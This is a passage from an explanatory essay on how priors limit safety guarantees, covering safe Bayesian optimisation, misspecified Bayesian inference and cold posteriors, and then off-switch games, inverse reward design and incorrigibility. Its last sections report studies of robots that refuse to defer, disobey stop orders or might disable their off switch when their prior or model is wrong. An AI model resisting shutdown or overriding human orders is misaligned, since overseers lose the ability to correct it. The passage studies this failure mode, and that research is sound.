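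Mathematicians have many formulas for the RKHS norm, which for some kernels is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these formulas and found none that turns what an engineer typically knows about a machine into an upper bound. The numerical methods they reviewed give lower bounds, but safety requires an upper bound. The engineer cannot find B by trial and error either, because the errors would be the safety violations the algorithm is meant to prevent. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on a norm bound, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

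As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt avoided the problem by using a rule of thumb, such as a constant β of 2, 3 or 4, instead of computing β. To test how this affects safety, they generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, and ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each. The versions with a norm bound were meant to be safe in at least 99% of runs. "Final performance" is how far the value of the best setting found rose from the safety limit towards the true maximum.

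| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
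| Slope bound (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The drone's clean record with β = 2 is compatible with these results, because on average 96% of the simulated runs were clean too.

With a norm bound of 2.5, fewer than 1% of runs broke the limit on average. Someone who believed that their machine was a random draw from the same source as these 100 functions could reasonably accept that rate. But the engineer has one machine, and if it resembles the worst function, more than one run in eight will break the limit. Setting the bound very high can prevent the algorithm from starting, as happened in about two-thirds of runs when the bound was twice the correct value. An engineer who doesn't know the true norm also can't tell which guesses are cautious. Violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues supplied the true norm but set the kernel's length-scale four times too long.

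### A limit on slope

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO, the last row of the table), takes the norm out of the safety test. It needs two numbers from the user. One is a *Lipschitz bound* L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance between settings, and the other is E, the largest possible measurement error. If the machine has just produced a measurement y, the true performance there is at least y − E, and at a setting a distance d away it is at least

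y − E − L × d

The algorithm allows the new setting if this figure is at least h. The guarantee holds with certainty when L and E are right. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad kernel can now only waste experiments. In the earlier example, with a measurement of 2 at gain 10 and no noise, gain 11 passes if L is at most 2, and gain 12 passes if L is at most 1.

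Fiedler and colleagues argue that slope bounds have a plain meaning and that control engineers have long experience with them. This is an advantage, because an engineer who can't say whether an RKHS norm is 5 or 50 may well know whether changing the gain by one unit could ever change performance by more than 2. The error bound is more restrictive than it looks, since normally distributed noise, the textbook assumption, has no largest possible value.

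It is less clear that the engineer can get L right. In the comparison above, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, so LoSBO's perfect record shows how well it works with a correct bound. They also note that estimating L from data requires experiments, which must already be safe. The slope can also be steepest right where the system becomes unsafe. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose error is multiplied by a constant at each time step. With a constant of 0.9999, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps, and with 1.0001 it grows to about 22,000. A slope bound large enough to cover this jump would limit the algorithm to tiny changes everywhere else, while one taken from the well-behaved region would let it try unsafe settings.

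### Priors from related tasks

Engineers usually have data from earlier tuning sessions, which could replace some of the guesswork in choosing a prior. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the Gaussian-process prior from such data, for example from the same robot under different conditions. They build on F-PACOH, a method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, in which neural networks supply the prior mean and the kernel. F-PACOH fits these networks to the old data and, where those data are sparse, pulls the prior towards a plain Gaussian process with wide uncertainty.

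Someone still has to choose the plain process, and a bad choice would bring back the original problem. Rothfuss and colleagues choose its length-scale and variance by testing candidates on the old data and picking those that give the narrowest well-calibrated confidence intervals. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made safe optimisation faster without compromising safety.

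The method assumes that the old tasks are representative of the new one, for instance that all of them are random draws from the same source. A car developer makes the same assumption when arguing from its earlier products, but it is easier to defend here, where the old data can come from the same robot. However, a worn bearing or a heavier load could put the new task outside the range of the old ones. And if the old data come from earlier safe tuning sessions, as Rothfuss and colleagues suggest they might, they contain few measurements from the unsafe region and therefore little information about how abruptly performance collapses there.

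### Estimating the bound during the run

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm bound but estimates it from the measurements as they arrive. The norm of the fitted mean curve tends to underestimate the true norm, so the algorithm trains a neural network to predict the true norm, using artificial functions whose norms are known. It then checks the prediction against thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far. The bound must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. For a test function with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

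The guarantee holds only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the user has limited the random functions to small bumps. They tested the algorithm on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven horizontal arm has to balance a rod upright. The algorithm tried 15 settings without a failure.

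The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a ranking. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and discards just under 80 with the largest norms. It then uses the largest remaining norm as the bound, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. The bound was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions. In simulations that included a lunar lander and a four-legged walker, the algorithm improved every controller without breaking the safety limit, while SafeOpt with a low norm bound broke it repeatedly. On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm ran 30 experiments safely and improved the controller substantially.

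For these settings, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of at least 89%, assuming that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the functions the computer generates. Tokmak and colleagues accept that this assumption imposes a prior on f and in effect returns them to the Bayesian setting. The 89% comes mostly from a 90% probability that the norm bound is high enough. By their formula, raising that 90% to 99.9% would take about 6,600 random functions instead of 1,000, and no further experiments on the pendulum. No experiments are needed because the added certainty concerns only the generated functions, and generating more of them provides no evidence that the pendulum behaves like one of them.

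## Regression and neural networks: posteriors built on a wrong model

Algorithms such as SafeOpt are safe only if the assumptions in the prior hold for the machine. Almost every statistical model makes some false assumptions, and statisticians usually hope that these do little damage. They expect that, with enough data, the posterior will concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth, even if no hypothesis is exactly true. This can fail even in a problem as simple as fitting a curve to points. Neural networks add another difficulty, because nobody knows exactly what assumptions their priors encode.

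### A regression with unequal noise

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a coin toss for each data point. On heads, they drew an input x at random between −1 and 1 and set the output y to zero plus random noise. On tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0), with no noise. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, and about half the points lie exactly on it.

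The agent's hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. Equal noise was the only false assumption. The hypotheses included the flat line, which had substantial prior probability.

After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior swung up and down instead of lying flat. The agent predicted well when it saw only the noisy points, so the poor fit came from adding about 50 perfectly accurate ones. As more data arrived, the posterior shifted its weight to increasingly complex curves.

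In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the polynomials with 50 separate inputs, only four of which affected the output. Over the first 100 data points, the agent's squared error averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis, and the agent underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 inputs than with 50, which suggests that it might never recover with no limit on complexity. Most of the other priors they tried did not help.

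The posterior favors the complex curves because an average of many hypotheses can imitate noise that is low at x = 0 and high elsewhere, which no single hypothesis can represent. A high-degree polynomial can pass through zero and close to most of the scattered points, so it can be paired with a low noise level everywhere. Many such curves agree at x = 0 and differ elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, like the real noise.

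Suppose the flat line has its best noise variance, 1/40, and the averaged forecast has a tenth of that variance at x = 0. The averaged forecast then gives each point at (0, 0) a probability density 3.2 times as high as the flat line does. Its curve would have to differ from the true curve by about 0.24 at a typical noisy point to cancel this advantage, which is slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise there. An agent can therefore forecast the data better than the best single hypothesis while its curve is badly wrong.

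Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, and it is a useful warning sign. If the data really came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the probability that the averaged forecast beats that hypothesis by K units of log score (the sum of the log probabilities assigned to the data) is at most e^−K. In one run, the averaged forecast's lead passed 30 units after about 90 data points. Under the agent's own model, a lead that large has a probability of less than one in ten trillion, so the agent had strong evidence that its model or prior was wrong, but it had no way to act on this through Bayes' rule.

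### SafeBayes

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen test is *tempering*, which here means raising the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 0.4, 100 data points count as 40.

η is hard to choose. The natural Bayesian approach, picking the η whose averaged forecasts best predict the data, tends to give a value close to 1 because ordinary Bayes is already good at averaged forecasts in this setting. SafeBayes instead scores the hypotheses individually. For each candidate η, it takes the data points in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and averages the log loss (the negative log score) of the hypotheses in that posterior on the next point. It keeps the η with the lowest total loss.

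Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the outcome that occurs next. Their averaged forecast is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate losses is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the average of the separate losses, so it penalises a posterior whose hypotheses disagree.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and produced a nearly flat curve. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in most experiments. It did better in one, because the real effects were much smaller than the prior implied.

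Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose data that would cause trouble, and they say further study is needed to find out whether real data behave like this. Misspecification can also cause other problems, such as a posterior that never settles when an agent considers only two biased coins and the real coin is fair.

Tempering also can't repair a prior that is wrong about a rare harm. With η = 0.4, the agents in the opening example would count 1,000 clean trials as 400. The uniform prior's estimate would rise from 1 in 1,002 to 1 in 402, and the optimistic prior's from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000. Both agents would become more cautious, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of 100.

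### A prior over weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called *weights*. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the data. A *Bayesian neural network* puts a prior over all possible settings and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior.

The standard prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Researchers use it mainly because it is convenient. Nobody has a view on what a single weight should be in a network that reads scans, even though a doctor may have a view on how often a certain scan shows a tumour. The formula also doesn't make clear what the prior implies about the network's outputs, because the weights interact through many layers.

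Researchers can, however, draw networks from the prior and examine their predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network assigned almost all the photographs to a few classes, but these classes differed between networks, so the ten classes came out roughly equal when averaged over 100 networks. The prior therefore looks neutral on average, even though almost every network drawn from it is strongly biased toward a few classes, whatever the photographs show.

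In a small model, the data would soon overwhelm such a prior. But Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that modern networks often have at least as many weights as training examples, so the prior keeps its influence.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also compared the predictions of the ordinary posterior with those of tempered versions. They tempered the posterior by raising all of it to the power 1/T, where T is the *temperature*. At T = 0.1, each data point counts ten times, and the prior becomes sharper by the same factor. As T approaches zero, the tempered posterior concentrates on the weight settings with the highest posterior density.

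On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 improved the posterior's predictions substantially, and even at T = 0.0001 they were better than the single network's. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at temperatures below 1 the *cold posterior effect*.

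They could not sample the posterior exactly, so they checked whether their approximation caused the effect. The approximation passed their diagnostic tests, and on small networks it agreed closely with a more exact method. When they generated artificial data from the prior, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts when the prior and likelihood are right. The effect persisted when they changed the variance of the normal prior, and it was stronger in larger networks.

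SafeBayes improved predictions by giving the data less weight, but the opposite change improved these networks. Giving the data more weight is alarming for risk estimates. An agent with a uniform prior and T = 0.1 would count 1,000 clean trials as 10,000, estimate the risk at 1 in 10,002, and just pass a threshold of 1 in 10,000. A temperature that works well on ordinary photographs is no evidence that this confidence is justified for a harm the agent has never seen.

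### A much more exact posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a far more exact method. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weight settings, and records its position at intervals. If the simulation runs for long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. The researchers used the whole training set at every step, which took 512 specialised chips. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 720 networks, which took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They used the method to study the posterior and did not recommend it for practical use.

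At T = 1, the averaged networks beat both a single ordinary network and an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks on photographs and film reviews. On the film reviews, T = 1 also gave better accuracy than any other temperature tested. The exact prior mattered little. Every prior variance tested beat ordinary training, and three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the reviews. The researchers concluded that a network's design affects its predictions more than the prior over its weights does.

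This is good evidence that a crude prior can work well on test data that resemble the training data. But the same networks did badly on corrupted photographs, and a single ordinary network was more accurate at high levels of corruption.

### Why cooling helps

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmented copies carry some extra information, so it may be reasonable to count each image as more than one data point. But the copies are not independent, and Noci and colleagues note that ten copies should certainly count for less than ten separate photographs.

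Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues found the effect on film reviews, where they did not use it. Izmailov and colleagues' result on the same reviews does not settle the matter, since they changed the prior variance from 1 to 1/40 as well as the sampling method.

Laurence Aitchison proposed another cause in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). The makers of standard image collections discard pictures that are hard to label. Suppose they keep a picture only if three people independently give it the same label. If a hypothesis gives each person a probability p of choosing that label, the probability that all three choose it is p³. The correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the third power, so tempering the likelihood with a temperature of about 1/3 is Bayes' rule with the right model. Noci and colleagues produced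 a cold posterior by artificially curating data this way, but found none in a real curated dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also concludes that curation explains only part of the effect.

The prior is the remaining possible explanation for the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues tested it by training networks on random subsets of the data. The prior enters the posterior once, while the likelihood has a factor for every data point, so a bad prior should do the most harm when there is little data. If curation caused the effect, the best temperature would be the same for every subset size. The results linked the effect strongly to the prior. Other researchers had already found that priors allowing occasional large weights reduce the effect, most clearly in simple networks. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* notes that priors fitted partly to the data seem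 to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in large ones.

Noci and colleagues produced cold posteriors with each of the three causes alone, so they expect no simple fix. In all three cases, the model is wrong about how much information each label carries. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) traces the effect to networks that underfit, or that expect more noise in the labels than there is, and explores whether a prior favouring confident predictions could replace cooling. Such a prior would at least make the assumption explicit, so that others could dispute it.

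### Inputs unlike the training data

In a companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated the failure on corrupted images. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the averaged networks were over five percentage points more accurate than a single network with the same prior that used only its most probable weights. On heavily pixelated photographs, the averaged networks were 44% accurate, while the single network was 69% accurate.

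The explanation is easiest to see in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where some pixels near the border are black (value zero) in every training image. The network multiplies these pixels by their weights and always gets zero, so the data provide no information about those weights. Their posterior is therefore identical to their prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. Suppose 100 such pixels have weights with a standard deviation of 1, and a corrupted image gives each pixel a value of 0.5. Each neuron in the first layer then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 5. The single network isn't affected because it sets these weights to zero, their most probable value under the prior.

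Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two sensors always agreed during training, for example, the weight on the difference between them keeps its prior, and the predictions become erratic when the sensors first disagree. On images of digits with added fog or brightness, one version of the averaged networks did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but hurt on other corruptions, and they gave little benefit overall.

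One remedy is a prior that gives the first layer's weights very little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. In several tests, this prior made Bayesian averages of networks roughly as robust as ensembles of ordinary networks, although a single network still did better on photographs with altered contrast.

The new prior encodes the belief that unfamiliar input patterns don't matter. That belief is sensible for specks at the edge of a picture, but it could be disastrous for a warning light that never came on during training. The single network would ignore the light, and the averaged networks would react to it at random. Choosing a better prior requires knowing what the light is for.

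### Priors over functions and datasets

Much recent work tries to express the prior in terms people can judge. One approach starts with a prior over the network's outputs, often a Gaussian process, and looks for weights that match it. An engineer can then specify how quickly predictions should change as the input changes, instead of guessing at weights. But the engineer must still choose a length-scale, the same problem that caused the safety violations in machine tuning.

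*Prior-fitted networks* use a computer program as the prior. The program generates a very large number of synthetic datasets, hides some of the answers in each, and trains a network to predict them from the rest. The trained network can then make predictions from a real dataset without further training. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, is the best-known example. If training uses log loss, the best possible predictor for datasets from the generator is exactly the posterior predictive distribution. For example, if the generator picks a harm rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulates trials, a perfectly trained network given 1,000 trials without harm will forecast harm on the next trial with probability 1 in 1,002.

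People can inspect the synthetic datasets, which is an improvement on a prior over weights. But the generator assigns zero probability to anything it never produces, such as a hazard that appears only in fog. The network also trains on few examples of rare hazards, so its approximation may be poor there.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) groups these networks with other "post-Bayes" methods, including the *martingale posterior*. This method starts with a rule for predicting the next observation, uses it to simulate many possible futures, fits the model to each, and treats the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The user doesn't have to state a prior, but the prediction rule can contain one. For example, if the rule forecasts harm with probability (1 + harms) ÷ (2 + trials), the simulated futures reproduce the posterior from the uniform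 prior exactly.

Large language models are far too big for the kind of sampling that Izmailov and colleagues did on a small image classifier. A common compromise is to freeze the original weights and estimate a posterior over a small set of added ones. This measures uncertainty about the fine-tuning but treats the original weights as certain.

Simeone and Romano also note that reinforcement learning from human feedback has a Bayesian structure. This method trains a language model to score well on a learned model of human preferences, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The result has the same form as a tempered posterior, with the original model as the prior. However, it is a distribution over responses, not over hypotheses about the world, so it doesn't provide a probability of harm. Asking the model to state a probability is a different method.

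### Coverage without a prior

*Conformal prediction* needs no prior. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance, and an engineer has 999 test stops that were not used to train it. The engineer measures the network's error on each stop, sorts the errors by size, and uses the 900th smallest as a margin around every new prediction. If the old stops and the next one are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 1,000 is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 errors. It therefore has at least a 90% probability of falling within the margin, however bad the network is, although a bad network will have a wide margin.

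The guarantee holds without realizability or infinite data, so in those respects it is stronger than any guarantee from a posterior. But it doesn't make rare harms easier to estimate. To keep the probability of exceeding the margin at or below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 test stops, nearly the same as the number of clean trials the agent with the uniform prior needed.

The 90% is also an average over all stops. If 1% of them happen in fog, the margin can be too small on every foggy stop and still meet the guarantee. If the engineer tested only on clear days, the foggy stops are not exchangeable with the tests, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. The car's own behavior can also break exchangeability. If narrow margins lead it to brake later and harder, its new stops will no longer resemble the ones in the test.

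## The off-switch game and inverse reward design: priors over what people want

In the earlier cases, engineers knew which outcomes to avoid and were unsure only how likely those outcomes were. A robot that works for a person may also be unsure what that person wants, so it can't tell which outcomes are bad. Its hypotheses are then possible human goals, and the risk of an action is the probability that it is bad according to the person's real goal.

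### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that tries to achieve a human's goal without knowing exactly what it is. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, and the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

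- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the plan and waiting. The human then either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot's prior gives a 0.7 probability that the plan is worth +1 and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.1 on average. A rational human allows the plan only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7 on average. The gain of 0.6 from deferring is the probability of the bad case times the loss the human would prevent.

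Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot's prior gives some weight to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Deferring helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. A switch that lightning trips at random gives no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave it working.

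The gain from deferring depends on the prior. If the robot gives the bad case a probability of only 0.001, acting is worth 0.997 and deferring 0.999, a gain of 0.002. If asking lowers the value by 0.01, through delay or use of the human's time, the robot acts without asking. If the bad case is true, the robot then causes a loss of 2 that asking would have prevented.

If acting looks better than switching off, the agent should act without asking only when the risk of harm is below the penalty for asking divided by the loss from harm. That threshold is 0.5% here, and would be one in a million if the loss were 10,000. The same reasoning supports designs in which an agent hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations.

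Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She allows a plan worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/s)), where a larger s means more errors. With s = 1, she allows a plan worth +1 about 73% of the time and a plan worth −2 about 12% of the time. The table assumes that asking does not itself reduce utility.

| Prior probability of the bad case | Acting | Deferring to a rational human | Deferring to a human who errs (s = 1) |
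|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

The robot defers to the error-prone human only if it gives the bad case a probability above about 13%. Below that, it expects to lose more from the good plans she stops than it gains from the bad plans she catches. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident in its plan will also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

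*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Both analyses assume that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

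### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers usually tell a robot what they want by writing a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the robot does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat this formula as evidence about the designer's goal instead of as the goal itself. In the paper's example, a designer expects her robot to cross dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her formula gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that meets lava may drive into it.

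The method assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Each possible reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let φ be the average feature counts of the routes that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The posterior over the true weights is

P(w | stated reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

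Here P(w) is the prior, and w·φ is the score the training behaviour would get if w were the true reward. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated, so the formula measures how good her choice was compared with the alternatives. Computing Z(w) exactly would require finding the best behaviour for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it.

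The training routes cross no lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and the stated reward provides no evidence about it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. The same thing happened to the weights on border pixels that were black in every training image. Those neural networks made erratic predictions, but a robot that represents its uncertainty about lava can avoid the lava.

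Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produce this caution by drawing a sample of rewards from the posterior and choosing the route that does best under the worst of them. They take the worst case separately at each step, which worked better than taking one worst case for the whole route. Averaging over the posterior would not produce the same caution, because if the prior for the lava weight is centred on zero, lava is neutral under the average reward.

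Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves 4 points, and the prior allows lava weights from −10 to 10. In the worst case the shortcut loses 6 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. If the prior allows only weights from −1 to 1, the shortcut gains at least 3 points, and the robot drives into the lava. Sampling can also miss the danger. If the weights that make lava deadly have 0.1% of the posterior probability, a sample of 100 rewards will contain none of them about 90% of the time.

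A worst case also needs a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad compared with something. If the robot compares every route with staying put, it tends to stay put when it is unsure. In the paper's tests, comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Apart from the targets, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers measured how often the robot's route touched it.

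In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the training map gave no information about whether to avoid it. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell during training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took the stated reward literally might head for the lava. The cautious robot took into account that the designer could have meant either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

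In two harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell and no label for lava. When the designer's reward was a formula fitted to the raw measurements, the robot still mostly avoided lava. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design won't work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wants. The method also assumes that designers make independent errors, although a designer who forgets lava once may well forget it every time. The follow-up method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still needs a prior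 over the true rewards.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when such a robot contains a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do. But in 10% of games, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates a value of 54 where the true value is −50.

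The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The fault coincides with the −50 case in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The human can't earn more than 2 in any game, so she loses on average however well she plays. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the robot is forced to obey, the human can average a positive score. For example, she averages 0.9 if she always orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. But forced obedience doesn't help if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can press the switch.

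Carey says that a trivial change to the game would show the same problem with a wrong prior. Suppose the robot calculates values correctly and must decide whether to continue, which is worth 2 or −50, or stop, which is worth 0. It believes that the human gives the wrong order once in 200 times, so an order to stop multiplies the odds that continuing is worth −50 by 199. The robot stops only if the probability of that outcome is then above 1 in 26. If its prior was below about 1 in 5,000, it treats the order as a mistake and continues. A second order would convince a robot with a prior of 1 in 100,000 to stop, if it treats the human's errors as independent, but the harm may already have happened.

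*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that an agent can fail to do everything we want and still be far from one that would cause a catastrophe despite emphatic warnings. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that AI systems won't care what people want, but it doesn't address Carey's case, in which the robot is trying to serve the human and misjudges what she wants.

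A robot can also go wrong when its model of people's preferences leaves out something they care about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a human who gives orders, sometimes mistakenly, and a robot that infers her preferences from them. With a correct model and prior, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preferences does at least as well as one that obeys every order, because it can correct her mistakes. But when the robot's model lacked some features that mattered to her, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

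Suppose a car's prior allows only two possibilities, that its passenger wants to go as fast as possible or as slowly as possible. If she orders a medium speed because she gets carsick, neither preference explains the order, so the car treats it as a mistake. Repeating the order won't help, because the prior gives the true explanation a probability of zero.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and counts how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. If it would have refused too many, its model is probably wrong, so it goes on obeying. This improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were. However, the test detects only errors that show up in the orders. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It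 predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then takes the bad action every time.

### What a broader prior costs

One remedy is to give the robot more hypotheses. When Milli and colleagues added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot, and its performance converged to the best possible. They conclude that extra features are far safer than missing ones. Adding features is a good approach when designers can list the ones that might matter, but it doesn't help with features nobody thought of.

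A broader prior also makes the robot ask more questions. In the off-switch example, a robot that raises its estimated probability of the bad case from 0.1% to 1% will ask every time. If the true probability is 0.1%, asking 1,000 times loses 10 points and prevents, on average, one loss of 2 points. If the bad case lost 10,000 points instead, the same questions would be well worth asking. A broad prior is therefore easiest to justify when mistakes could be catastrophic, and the extra questions are most annoying in ordinary use.

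Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a version of the off-switch game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the customer, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In Lavaland, worst-case planning would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests addressing this by asking the designer follow-up questions.

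Watching people doesn't always narrow a broad prior. If the road to the airport is also the road to the hospital, seeing someone take it doesn't reveal which one they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot that learns by watching can't become certain of the human's true goal if every action that is best for that goal is also best for another, even if the human never errs. If the same action is the only best one for both goals, seeing it leaves the prior odds between them unchanged.

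### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even with a good prior, the robot may not defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. Only the human knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

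| Human's system | Value of running old-version code | Value of running new-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

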